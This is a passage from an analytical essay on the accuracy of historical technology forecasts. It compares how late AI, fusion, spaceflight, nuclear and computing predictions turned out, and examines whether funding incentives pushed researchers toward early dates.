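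Other graders have reached different totals. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, found that 49% of the items had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% had come close. Rantanen (2007) counted only about 20 innovations that had happened by then.

Much of this disagreement comes from the wording of the items. Albright's judges agreed closely about satellite broadcasts to homes, whose existence is easy to check. They disagreed most about items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which almost any exercise machine could satisfy. Only two of the hundred items in the *Daedalus* version include a price: a television for under $20 and photocopies for under a cent a page. Gordon and Helmer had admitted that the wording of RAND's questions had the same weakness.

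Several items also combine forecasts that turned out differently. One covers permanent crewed satellites, bases on the Moon and interplanetary travel. Crews have lived on the International Space Station continuously since November 2000, but nobody has lived on the Moon or visited another planet. A grader can reasonably call that item a hit, a partial hit or a miss.

### Were Kahn and Wiener overconfident?

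Muehlhauser thinks *The Year 2000* was hugely overconfident, because it seems to have expected 90 to 95 of its hundred forecasts to come true and only about 45 did. For comparison, he cites research in which untrained people were right on 70 to 80% of the general-knowledge questions they claimed to be 90% sure about.

He also considers a milder reading, in which Kahn and Wiener agreed only that 90 to 95 of the items had "a great likelihood" of happening, perhaps 65 to 90% each. They would then have expected at least 60 or so successes, still well above 45.

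Muehlhauser rejects the milder reading because of a second list, of 25 "less likely but important possibilities", which Kahn and Wiener called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". That range runs from odds of one to five, a probability of $1/6$ (about 17%), to odds of five to one, a probability of $5/6$ (about 83%). If every item on the main list was more likely than every item on the second, each of the hundred must have had a probability above 83%.

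This argument depends on reading Kahn and Wiener very literally. They may have meant only that the second list was less likely on the whole, in which case the two ranges could overlap. The phrase "almost certainly occur" in *Daedalus* supports Muehlhauser's view, but the phrase refers to innovation in an area, a weaker claim than success with every item. Kahn and Wiener also wrote in the book that they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

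Kahn and Wiener seem overconfident even without Albright's grades. Counting all of Hines's near misses as successes raises the total to 74%, still far short of 90%. The planning fallacy, at least in its usual form, can't explain this error because Kahn and Wiener weren't building these technologies, though they could have absorbed the optimism of the people who were.

It is harder to tell whether Kahn and Wiener were bad at choosing which technologies would succeed. A sceptic who rejected all hundred items would have been right about 55 of them, but this is a poor comparison because most inventions people could imagine in 1967 have never appeared. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts at the time to judge the same items. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), the nearest thing to a baseline, examined American predictions about technology and its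 effects. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and expertise in the relevant field made no difference to accuracy. Kahn and Wiener's success rate therefore looks fairly ordinary, though the two sets of predictions differ too much for a close comparison.

### Why computing did better

Albright sorted the items into nine fields, which Bell Labs' summary of his paper lists as computers and communication, aerospace, defence, materials, health, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, lifestyle, and infrastructure and transport. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than about 50% in any other field. Around 16 of the hundred items seem to belong to computers and communication. If so, the success rate for the other eight fields combined was a little under 40%.

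The economist John Kay noticed the same split before Albright. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), he found that the forecasts about electronics were mostly right but that very few of the others had come true. People did not have personal flying platforms, undersea colonies or harmless ways of overindulging. He thought automated grocery stores were technically possible but shoppers didn't want them, which would make that forecast a deployment error. Kay also wrote that Kahn and Wiener failed to foresee that people would own computers instead of using terminals connected to a central machine. This is a little unfair, because their list includes home computers and personal computing equipment as well as shared machines.

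Albright's explanation is that computers and communications equipment were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967 and continued to do so. Lower costs let more people experiment, which produced further improvements. Kahn and Wiener also did well with world population, another steady trend. They projected 6.4 billion people in 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

But other fields also had impressive trends in 1967. Airliner speeds had risen from about 200 miles per hour in the 1930s to nearly 600 by 1960, and Kahn and Wiener expected "giant supersonic jets" to follow. Kay argues that anyone projecting past progress in transport, materials and medicines would have expected far more than happened. Albright's advice to look for sustained trends is easier to follow in hindsight, because a forecaster also has to know which trends will last.

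The 80% figure also rests on fewer separate successes than it seems to. Pocket telephones, satellite television, video conferences and computerised banking could all follow once electronics and long-distance communication became cheap. Kahn and Wiener were right about that very important development, but the figure counts it several times.

### Useful computers and "true" AI

Kahn and Wiener put "true" artificial intelligence on the second list, along with the practical use of sustained fusion. Albright graded only the main list, so his 80% score for computing doesn't measure how well they forecast human-level AI.

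Kahn and Wiener made the same distinction in energy, putting widespread nuclear power from fission, which already worked, on the main list and fusion on the second. They gave no separate odds for AI or fusion, only a range of 17 to 83% for the whole group, so they treated both as roughly even bets by 2000. Neither had happened by then, nor had room-temperature superconductors or automated highways, which were on the same list. They seem to have been better at ranking technologies by difficulty than at judging how likely each one was, much like the Waterloo students with their theses.

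The Year 2000, written by two outsiders to AI, was wildly optimistic about hibernation but more cautious about AI than some of the field's founders. It said that "true" AI might well not arrive within 33 years. Simon had written in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work within twenty years. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, quoted in Muehlhauser's review of early AI forecasts, John McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. But Moravec wrote this 25 years later, and it fits poorly with the very wide range that McCarthy gave in 1972.

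One item on the main list shows how hard it was to separate useful computers from AI. Kahn and Wiener expected people to use computers widely for translation, teaching, medical diagnosis, traffic control, design and several other tasks, and "to some degree, as a general intellectual collaborator". Computers were doing design and traffic control long before 2000. But a general collaborator has to be able to discuss almost any subject, and no machine that could do so was widely available until chatbots based on large language models appeared in the early 2020s. Someone grading the item in 2000 could therefore have marked it right or wrong, depending on which of these uses they considered.

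### How late were the misses?

A yes-or-no score treats an innovation that arrived in 2001 the same as one that may never arrive. In 1998, Kay included effective control of appetite and weight among the failures, but American regulators approved the drug semaglutide for weight loss in 2021. Reusable boosters for cheap space launches were also late. SpaceX first reused an orbital booster in 2017.

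The ratios below treat 2000, 33 years after the book was published, as the forecast date. Kahn and Wiener thought AI and fusion had only roughly even odds of arriving by then.

| Forecast for 2000 | List | Position in December 2026 | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket telephones | Very likely | On sale by 1984 | 0.5 |
| Reusable boosters for cheap launches | Very likely | 2017 | 1.5 |
| Effective appetite and weight control | Very likely | 2021 | 1.6 |
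| Computers as general intellectual collaborators | Very likely | About 2023 | 1.7 |
| Human hibernation | Very likely | Not yet | At least 1.8 |
| "True" artificial intelligence | Less likely | Arguably now | About 1.8 |
| Practical use of sustained fusion | Less likely | Not yet | At least 1.8 |

Every item had the same 33-year deadline, so none can score above 1.8 before 2027, however far away it still is. AI and fusion therefore look equally late by this measure, although AI systems are already proving major theorems and no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid.

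## Funding and the incentive to promise early results

Kahn and Wiener had no AI laboratory to fund, yet they gave "true" AI roughly even odds of arriving by 2000. Simon, Minsky and the fusion physicists depended on agencies, military services and legislatures for research funding. If they named early dates to win money, their forecasts are poor evidence of what they believed, and the planning fallacy does not explain their errors.

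### Who paid, and on what terms

The first money for AI came from a charity, the Rockefeller Foundation. In August 1955 McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM asked it to pay for the Dartmouth workshop. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), describes artificial intelligence as a brand invented to win that funding. The proposal claimed that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" if a small group worked together for a summer. That claim was too hopeful, but the proposal gave no date for human-level AI.

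Military funding soon followed. The Air Force paid for most of RAND's work, including the research that led to the Logic Theorist. The Office of Naval Research supported Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early machine that learned from examples. From 1962 the most important patron was ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, where J. C. R. Licklider ran the computing office. He gave large, loosely defined grants to a few laboratories he trusted and set few milestones. His own forecast had given no firm date for the arrival of thinking machines, so nobody had to promise him an early one.

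In 1971 ARPA began a five-year programme to build a machine that could understand connected speech using a vocabulary of 1,000 words. A program at Carnegie Mellon University met this target in 1976, though it needed a narrow subject and a restricted grammar. ARPA then declined to fund the next stage.

American fusion researchers had to secure funding every year. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the programme, while one set of congressional committees authorised its spending and another appropriated the funds. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), written for the Congressional Research Service, traces 42 years of these decisions. In the early 1960s Congress twice told the AEC to choose between its five approaches to fusion, and the AEC replied that it was too soon to do so.

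NASA also needed money from Congress every year, but after 1961 it could cite a presidential commitment with a public deadline. Anyone who voted to cut Apollo's budget risked being blamed for a late landing.

### Promises as a way to raise money

The sociology of expectations studies how forecasts influence research before anyone can check them. Harro van Lente, one of its founders, argued in the 1990s that a technological promise attracts attention, guides researchers' efforts and justifies what they do. Once a patron accepts the promise, it becomes a requirement for the researchers. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), an editorial he co-wrote, sets out the approach. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars founded in 2002, holds that new fields often rely heavily on visionary claims and that the early hype often far exceeds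 the results.

Research funders also make promises, because they need funding themselves. In July 1958 the Navy, which was funding the perceptron, told reporters it expected the work to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its own existence. It hoped to have a first version, able to read and write, in about a year for $100,000.

None of this shows whether the people making a promise believe it. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg distinguishes honest optimism from strategic misrepresentation, deliberately distorting information to get something, such as approval for a project. His *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021) quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why his colleagues' cost estimates were always too low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

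Flyvbjerg debated this point with Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2003. He thought they had underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts, and he found years of steady overruns suspicious because experts should have learned from them. Kahneman and Lovallo doubted that people learn so reliably from mistakes. Flyvbjerg and Kahneman later agreed that both honest optimism and misrepresentation contribute, and that misrepresentation matters more as the stakes and political pressure rise.

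*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) offers a way to judge whether an inaccurate forecast is more likely to be an honest error or a deception. Honest errors are more likely where forecasters rarely get quick, clear feedback on similar cases, and deception where the people asking for money gain from a forecast that their funder can't easily check. Rail projects, for example, usually compete with each other for grants, whereas road agencies tend to get a block of money to divide up themselves. Cost overruns are about twice as large for rail, and planners overestimate rail passengers by around 100% on average but show no such bias for road traffic. In a study of 234 projects, "deliberately slanted forecasts" were a stated main cause of inaccuracy for 25% of rail projects and none of the road projects. Money may not explain the whole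 difference, because planners also build more roads than railways and so have more chances to learn.

Fusion researchers competed for money more than AI researchers did in the 1960s, but they don't seem to have made bolder forecasts. This is some evidence against the idea that competition for money produced the early dates. Bhabha, writing about fusion, and Simon, writing about AI, both allowed twenty years for their largest forecasts. Cockcroft, also writing about fusion, and Simon both allowed ten years for a smaller step.

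Patrons can also end up with overoptimistic researchers when nobody exaggerates at all. Suppose a machine will take 30 years to build and five laboratories make honest estimates. The estimates are right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years. The lowest of five such estimates averages

$$30 - 1.16 \times 10 \approx 18 \text{ years}$$

A funder who always chooses the most optimistic laboratory will therefore tend to choose one that sincerely expects success in 18 years, giving a lateness ratio of about 1.6. This selection effect could explain a moderate error, but it could explain a ratio of 4 only if the laboratories disagreed much more widely.

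### Were private estimates more cautious?

The best evidence of private doubt comes from Concorde. Stephen Enke found British officials despairing of the project in January 1966, about a year before British and French officials projected sales of 350 aircraft. Even this is one visitor's impression of the mood in London, and the officials he met may not have been the ones who made the forecast.

The public promises about the Moon landing, by contrast, were more cautious than NASA's internal estimates. NASA's internal target was 1967, but Kennedy told the public it would happen by the end of the decade. James Webb also roughly doubled his staff's cost estimate before he went to Congress. Webb had good reason to be careful, because the deadline was close enough for people to hold him responsible if NASA missed it. An AI researcher who promised a thinking machine in twenty years was much less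 likely to be held responsible for missing the date.

For fusion, the surviving documents mostly match the public statements. Henri de Laboulaye's pessimistic 1958 memo repeated what scientists had said openly, and the US Atomic Energy Commission was just as cautious in its 1966 report to Congress, which funded it. No private estimate by Bhabha seems to have been found, so it is hard to judge whether he believed his public forecast.

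The AI record is thinner. McCarthy was as vague about dates in his 1972 letter to Michie as he later was with a reporter. Simon told a class in January 1956 that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over the Christmas holidays, so he was at least as excited in the classroom as in public. Only Hans Moravec's much later recollection of McCarthy's ten-year goal for his Stanford project hints at a bolder promise to a funder. Little is known about what Minsky told ARPA in private. A systematic search of the grant applications would be a much better test than these few documents.

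For *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003), Brown and Michael interviewed people involved in xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients, and concluded that researchers often make forceful promises in public while being uncertain in private. They think a scientist is both a researcher who knows what can go wrong and an entrepreneur who has to attract investment. This is plausible, but it can explain almost any statement after the fact, since a cautious remark can be attributed to the researcher and a bold one to the entrepreneur. Testing it for Simon or Bhabha would require comparing what the same man told different audiences in the same year.

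### Did people with nothing to gain give later dates?

If money drove the early dates, people with no financial stake should have been noticeably more cautious, but in AI they were only a little more cautious. RAND's anonymous automation panel had nothing to gain from bold forecasts, yet it expected a machine with a high IQ to take only six years longer than Simon expected for machines that could do any work. The scientists Michie polled were much more cautious, but most worked in or near AI and had as much at stake as anyone.

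In fusion, financial interest was a poor predictor of optimism. The doubters Teller, Spitzer and Artsimovich all depended on government money for their research. The optimist Bhabha had no fusion machine to fund, although he ran India's atomic energy programme and benefited from general enthusiasm about the atom. General Electric, which had turned pessimistic by 1965, is a better example of a disinterested judge because it was risking its own money.

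Brown and Michael borrow the idea of the "certainty trough" from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, and it fits fusion quite well. MacKenzie argued that the people who produce technical knowledge are unsure of it because they see how it is made, that committed outsiders distrust it for other reasons, and that the most certain people are those in between, who rely on results they didn't produce. Bhabha, a physicist and administrator at some distance from the experiments, belongs in the trough, but Simon doesn't because he was writing the programs himself.

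Forecasters with no stake in a program are not always more accurate. George Low's committee correctly forecast the date of the Moon landing even though it worked for NASA, the agency seeking the money, while Donald Hornig's panel was wrong about the date despite having nothing to gain from the program.

### Did forecasts become bolder near budget decisions?

Space planners often promised early results when they were seeking funding or approval. The armed services gave early dates for reaching the Moon while they were competing for the job, and von Braun brought his Mars date forward when a committee was deciding what should follow Apollo. NASA's Shuttle estimates are harder to explain by this incentive alone. The agency had to persuade the White House budget office that the Shuttle would pay for itself, which depended on frequent flights. But in 1973, a year after winning approval, it was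 still scheduling about 60 flights a year, so its planners may well have believed the figure.

For fusion, Rowberg's history lets readers compare the dates that officials gave Congress with what Congress did next. In the table, "scientific feasibility" means roughly that a plasma could release as much energy as is needed to heat it.

| Year | Date before Congress | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
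| 1967 | Scientific feasibility in 10 to 11 years | Agreed, but a year later its atomic energy committee withdrew support for doubling the budget |
| 1971 | Scientific feasibility by 1980, with enough money | Gave more than the AEC had requested |
| 1974 | Demonstration reactor in the late 1990s, not the mid-1990s | Authorised more money and ordered faster work |
| 1976 | Demonstration reactor between 2005 and 2010 | Called the slippage "unacceptable", authorised more money and set a late-1990s goal |
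| 1980 | Demonstration reactor by 2000, in Congress's own Act | Did not appropriate the money |
| 1984 | Practical fusion power 40 to 50 years away | A House committee expressed concern and proposed cutting the request by $64 million |

The 1971 hearings fit the incentive account, because officials offered an early date on condition of more money and got the money. The next two rows don't fit it, because in 1974 and 1976 officials gave Congress later dates than before, and the committee responded by authorising more money. The pressure for an early date came from the legislators, who were worried about energy supplies. The date of 2005 to 2010 also reflected a budget decision, since the administration had chosen a slower and cheaper programme than the one its planners thought could produce a reactor in 1998. Van Lente's idea describes these years well, because the AEC's earlier promise had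 become a requirement, which Congress enforced when the agency tried to back away from it.

In AI, the timing of forecasts looks most suspicious in 1972, when the Science Research Council, which funded most British university science, asked the fluid dynamicist James Lighthill to review the field. Lighthill wrote in his report that able and respected scientists had written to him about the possibility of an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and of machines exceeding human intelligence by 2000. His advice would affect AI's budget, and their dates were far earlier than most of those in Michie's poll. Still, these scientists may simply have belonged to the optimistic quarter of the field identified in the poll.

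Muehlhauser quotes Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory after Minsky, as telling *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". The remark is valuable evidence because Winston was an insider with no motive to invent it. But the famous forecasts date from between 1957 and 1970, and for much of that time ARPA was funding the leading laboratories generously. If Winston was thinking of the leaner 1970s, his remark doesn't explain those forecasts.

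### What happened when the promises failed

In the abstract of the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1972), Lighthill says he was describing how AI looked to a layman after two months of reading. He divided the field into three parts and approved of two of them, advanced automation, such as work on factory machines, and the use of computers to study the brain. He was scathing about the third, a "bridge" meant to connect the other two, which consisted largely of building robots and general reasoning programs. He thought it had achieved far less than its researchers had promised.

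Lighthill's review was less independent than it looked. Agar (2020) shows in *What is science for?* that the council steered Lighthill at the outset, and argues that throughout his career Lighthill believed the best research stays close to practical problems. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council was concerned about costs. In a public debate with Lighthill, McCarthy objected that physicists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it. As McCarthy recalled, Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too, a standard that would also have ended funding for fusion.

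The council published the report in 1973 with comments from four other scientists, including Michie. According to one standard history, the British government then ended support for AI in all but two universities. Funding resumed in the early 1980s under a national computing programme, whose officials used the term "intelligent knowledge-based systems" to avoid "artificial intelligence".

The US Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment in late 1969. It barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. Congress loosened the wording a year later, but ARPA continued to move towards projects with military uses.

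Historians disagree about how much harm this did. Many accounts date the first "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest, from about 1973. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, agreed that the amendment and the Lighthill report made basic research harder to fund, but he called the decade from 1975 "boomtimes" because the promise of useful applications kept total funding up. Haigh denies that there was a winter in the 1970s, pointing out that membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. But membership measures interest, and a field can gain members while its laboratories lose grants. In an interview with TWiT, a podcast network, Haigh accepted that MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon had suffered a funding "frost" and thought that people at these laboratories had created the idea of a general freeze.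 He wrote in a later column for Communications of the ACM that the real winter followed the collapse of a government-funded boom in the 1980s.

Congress was more patient with fusion. The first Reagan budget requested $460 million for it, up from $396 million, while cutting the request for renewable energy by almost two thirds. Serious cuts began in the mid-1980s, after oil prices had fallen and officials had started to say that commercial fusion was 40 to 50 years away. By 1989 Congress was complaining that the date kept moving further away. Rowberg found that Congress mentioned no explicit target date after the late 1980s. In 1995 Congress appropriated 40% less than the Department of Energy had requested and told the department to concentrate on the science.

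AI researchers likewise stopped giving dates. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed the possibility that human-level AI might arrive in the medium term. The incentive account does not easily explain this change. Patrons had become more demanding and the leading laboratories found it harder to get money, so on that account researchers should have promised that human-level AI would arrive sooner. Instead they promised smaller things, such as programs that could match a specialist at one task.

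### Bold forecasts with no grant at stake

Simon made his ten-year predictions at a banquet for operations researchers, who could not award him a grant. His forecast about the chess championship probably would not have impressed the Air Force either. He may still have been promoting his field, and fame can eventually attract money. But if he had cared mainly about his reputation with funders, he would have had little reason to choose a deadline that fell in the middle of his career, when he would have to answer for a failure. He was still defending the predictions at 82.

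Funding incentives explain I. J. Good's forecasts even less well. He ran no AI laboratory, and he gave his guesses with wide margins of error, which someone trying to sell a project would leave out. Minsky's prediction that a generation would be enough to develop AI appeared in a textbook on the theory of computation, whose readers were mostly students.

Businesses make similar errors with their own money. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a RAND study of 44 chemical plants that used new processes and belonged to companies such as 3M, du Pont and Texaco. On average, the plants cost more than twice the initial estimates, and a year after opening about half were producing less than 75% of their design capacity. Managers inside a company also compete for its funds, so some may have deliberately given optimistic figures. But they had to run the plants afterwards, which gave them a reason to estimate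 accurately. Simon and Good had no such project to propose.

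## Lateness and kinds of error compared

Simon and Newell allowed ten years for a computer to become chess champion, but it took 40. NASA's planners allowed nine years for a Moon base, and 57 years later nobody has built one. Across all the forecasts that gave dates, AI was about as far behind schedule as fusion and much further behind than computing hardware. Most of the AI and fusion forecasts failed because nobody could build the technology in time, whereas forecasts for nuclear electricity and Concorde sales failed because demand was too low.

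### The scores

Simon and Newell made their chess forecast in 1957 for 1967. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 40 years after the forecast rather than 10, so the lateness ratio is 4.0.

In 1955 Bhabha allowed 20 years for fusion, and his ratio of elapsed to forecast time depends on what counts as success. JET's 2 megawatts of fusion power in 1991 would give 36/20, or 1.8. Ignition at the National Ignition Facility in 2022 would give 67/20, or about 3.4. If he meant electricity on a grid, that still hasn't happened after 71 years, so the ratio is at least 71/20, or 3.55.

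In August 1969, von Braun proposed landing people on Mars in August 1982, 13 years later. More than 57 years have passed since his proposal without a landing, so the ratio of actual to planned time is at least 57.3/13, or 4.4. Kennedy's deadline allowed 8.6 years for the Moon landing, which took 8.2, a ratio of 0.95.

The table shows the same calculation for 35 forecasts by individuals and official bodies. It leaves out surveys, most repeated estimates of the same event, and forecasts with no clear outcome. A plus sign means the event hasn't happened, so the ratio is a lower bound. Forecasts whose funding conditions weren't met are scored as if they had no conditions.

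| Forecast | Interval (years) | Years taken or elapsed | Lateness ratio | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | | | | |
| Turing 1950: five-minute imitation game | 50 | 64 to 75 | 1.3 to 1.5 | Capability |
| Dostert 1954: useful translation | 5 | More than 12 | More than 2.4 | Capability |
| Simon and Newell 1957: chess champion | 10 | 40 | 4.0 | Capability |
| Simon and Newell 1957: new theorem | 10 | 39 to 69 | 3.9 to 6.9 | Capability |
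| Simon and Newell 1957: psychology as programs | 10 | 69+ | 6.9+ | Deployment |
| Good 1959: useful artificial brain | 20 | About 67 | About 3.4 | Capability |
| Simon 1960: any work | 20 | 66+ | 3.3+ | Capability |
| Good 1965: ultraintelligent machine | 35 | 61+ | 1.7+ | Capability |
| Minsky 1967: AI substantially solved | 30 | About 59 | About 2.0 | Capability |
| **Fusion** | | | | |
| Bhabha 1955: fusion electricity | 20 | 71+ | 3.6+ | Capability |
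| Bishop, late 1950s: power-producing device | 20 | 68+ | 3.4+ | Capability |
| Cockcroft 1958: break-even | 10 | 64 | 6.4 | Capability |
| Rose 1968: fusion on the grid | 35 | 58+ | 1.7+ | Capability |
| US plan 1976: demonstration reactor | 22 | 50+ | 2.3+ | Funding condition |
| **Spaceflight** | | | | |
| Kennedy 1961: Moon landing | 8.6 | 8.2 | 0.95 | None |
| NASA schedule 1961: Moon landing | 5.6 | 7.6 | 1.4 | Capability |
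| Von Braun 1969: Mars landing | 13 | 57+ | 4.4+ | Funding condition |
| NASA plan 1969: Moon base | 9 | 57+ | 6.3+ | Funding condition |
| NASA 1972: first Shuttle flight | 7 | 9 | 1.3 | Capability |
| O'Neill 1974: space colony | 14 | 52+ | 3.7+ | Funding condition, then capability |
| **Nuclear fission** | | | | |
| US Air Force 1952: nuclear-powered flight | 5 | 74+ | 14.8+ | Capability |
| Britain 1955: 40% of electricity | 20 | 71+ | 3.6+ | Deployment |
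| AEC 1962: 40 gigawatts | 18 | 14 | 0.8 | None |
| AEC 1967: at least 120 gigawatts | 13 | 59+ | 4.5+ | Deployment |
| AEC 1972: at least 825 gigawatts | 28 | 54+ | 1.9+ | Deployment |
| **Supersonic airliners** | | | | |
| British committee 1959: 500 in demand | 11 | 67+ | 6.1+ | Both |
| Britain and France 1962: Concorde in service | 8 | 14 | 1.8 | Capability |
| FAA staff, about 1967: American airliner in service | 7 | 59+ | 8.4+ | Both |
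| British and French officials 1967: 350 Concordes | 13 | 59+ | 4.5+ | Deployment |
| **Computing hardware** | | | | |
| Turing 1950: memory of a billion bits | 50 | 35 to 50 | 0.7 to 1.0 | None |
| Moore 1965: 65,000 components | 10 | 10 to 15 | 1.0 to 1.5 | None, or capability |
| Ware 1965: a billion operations a second | 10 | 20 | 2.0 | Capability |
| Ware 1965: computers in most homes | 19 | 35 | 1.8 | Deployment |
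| RCA 1968: 220,000 American computers | 32 | 15 or less | Less than 0.5 | Deployment, too low |
| Bell 1975: an $8,000 computer | 22 | 22 | 1.0 | None |

### How much depends on the choices

Scores for events that haven't happened are easy to misread. Britain's 1955 plan for nuclear electricity has the same score as Bhabha's fusion forecast, although Britain soon had working nuclear power stations and nobody has yet built a fusion power station.

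A better test for such cases is whether the event came within twice the forecast interval. A forecast fails if the event came later than that or never came. The last column below applies this test and leaves out the three forecasts that haven't yet reached the limit. The medians use the lower figure where the main table gives a range.

| Field | Median lateness ratio | Median without failed funding conditions | Came true within twice the interval |
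|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2 of 8 |
| Fusion | 3.4 | 3.5 | 0 of 4 |
| Spaceflight | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3 of 6 |
| Nuclear fission | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1 of 4 |
| Supersonic airliners | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1 of 4 |
| Computing hardware | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6 of 6 |

Stricter or looser readings hardly change the result for AI. If useful translation arrived in 1970, when the US Air Force began using Systran, the ratio for Dostert's forecast is 3.2. If it arrived only when translation became reliably grammatical, around 2016, the ratio is 12.4. On a strict reading, no computer has ever held the world chess title, which would raise the chess forecast's ratio to at least 6.9. Applying all the strict readings raises AI's median only to 3.4. Fusion is more sensitive, because counting JET as fulfilling Bhabha's forecast lowers its median to 2.3.

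Funding conditions matter most in spaceflight. Excluding the three forecasts that depended on funding (the Mars landing, the Moon base and the space colony) cuts the field's median lateness by about half. But the three remaining spaceflight forecasts were for projects the government had already decided to fund, so they are a poor guide to how late a funded Mars landing would have been. None of the AI forecasts in the table depended on a level of funding, so the same adjustment does not change AI's median.

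Every field looks better, with a lower score, when the medians of RAND's 1964 panels replace the famous quotations. The machine with a high IQ scores 2.3 to 2.4, compared with at least 3.3 for Simon's forecast. Fusion scores at least 2.8, compared with at least 3.6 for Bhabha's, and the Mars landing scores at least 2.4, compared with at least 4.4 for von Braun's. The experts Michie polled in 1972 do better still, at 1.1 or more, but a fifty-year forecast made then could not have scored much higher by now.

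Hardware forecasts did better than AI forecasts under all of these choices. Whether AI or fusion ranks lower depends on the reading, so the scores don't show that either field's forecasts were worse. Whether AI forecasts did worse than spaceflight forecasts depends mainly on whether one excuses the planners who never got their funding.

### Why famous quotations can't give an average

People quote old forecasts because they were badly wrong, and rarely repeat cautious ones. For example, ten researchers might forecast that a machine will take 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 years to build, and it takes 50. Their median forecast of 55 years was slightly too pessimistic. But if later writers quote only the two boldest forecasts, the ratios of actual to predicted time are 5.0 and 2.5, and the whole field looks far too optimistic.

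Some cautious early forecasts about AI have been forgotten. Muehlhauser reprints a 1963 article in which Claude Shannon discussed simulating the brain's nerve cells. Shannon called the approach important, with "a long-range future", but did not expect spectacular results within a decade or two unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough. That was a good forecast, since artificial neural networks took about half a century to become the dominant method in AI. He also thought first-rate translation would need machines with some primitive notion of meaning, which might take time and "significant innovation".

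For some periods, there are too few quotations to show what the field believed. Muehlhauser notes that the search behind one widely used collection found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. Two were by Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz, and all three extrapolated trends in computing power.

The table therefore can't show how wrong the average AI researcher was. It is somewhat better for comparing fields, because forecasts were probably selected in much the same way in most of them. Writers remember Bhabha rather than Teller on fusion, and Simon rather than Shannon on AI. The Moon landing is an exception, since its best-known date is the one NASA met.

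### Larger samples of old forecasts

Collecting many forecasts and checking them all is a fairer way to estimate average error. The Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became part of Bryce Space and Technology, did this for the US Defense Department. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reported the first results. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) puts the sample at 310 forecasts.

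*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast interval on either side of the date, which means a lateness ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. By the same rule, between five and seven of the 35 forecasts in the main table succeeded, or 14 to 20%. The close match with the figure for longer forecasts is partly luck, because the table isn't a random sample. Turing's is the only AI forecast that could pass, and only if one accepts the 2014 chatbot as fulfilling it.

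A 2012 extension collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. New Space Economy reports that extrapolating numerical trends again worked better than asking for opinions, and forecasts about computers and robots again did better than others. Fye and colleagues had also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when.

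The third study, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), examined forecasts looking ten or more years ahead from 16 documents, including RAND's survey and *The Year 2000*. Researchers looked for at least two sources on each outcome and were able to judge 435 of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough to check. About a third succeeded under the 30% rule. Success rates were 37% for technology, 31% for energy, 41% for population and 18% for the economy.

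Success varied more between documents than between fields. About one in six of the RAND forecasts succeeded, compared with 12 of 32 from *The Year 2000* and 19 of 28 from *Outlook for Space*, a NASA study of the 1970s. NASA's planners worked from numerical trends, which may explain their success. But 79% of their forecasts needed what the graders called moderate interpretation, so the graders could have judged them generously.

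Mullins's test could show only that a forecasting method did worse than an uninformed guess, which would succeed 21% of the time. It therefore doesn't support Mullins's conclusion that every method did better. Expert opinion, which came almost entirely from the RAND survey, succeeded only 17% of the time. Technology forecasts as a whole clearly succeeded more than 21% of the time, though Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, doubts that this model of guessing is a useful baseline.

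Muehlhauser also warns against drawing major conclusions from the study, partly because of how it handled dates. One 1978 forecast was that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, but the study marked the forecast as a failure because employment had already reached 55% in 1985. Another forecast was that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. This was correct, but it didn't predict when anything would happen, so it has no timing error to measure.

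### Are forecasts usually too early?

Fye et al. and Mullins both found that events came earlier than forecast about as often as later. If that were true of technology in general, it would count strongly against the generic-bias explanation, because there would be no general optimism for AI researchers to share.

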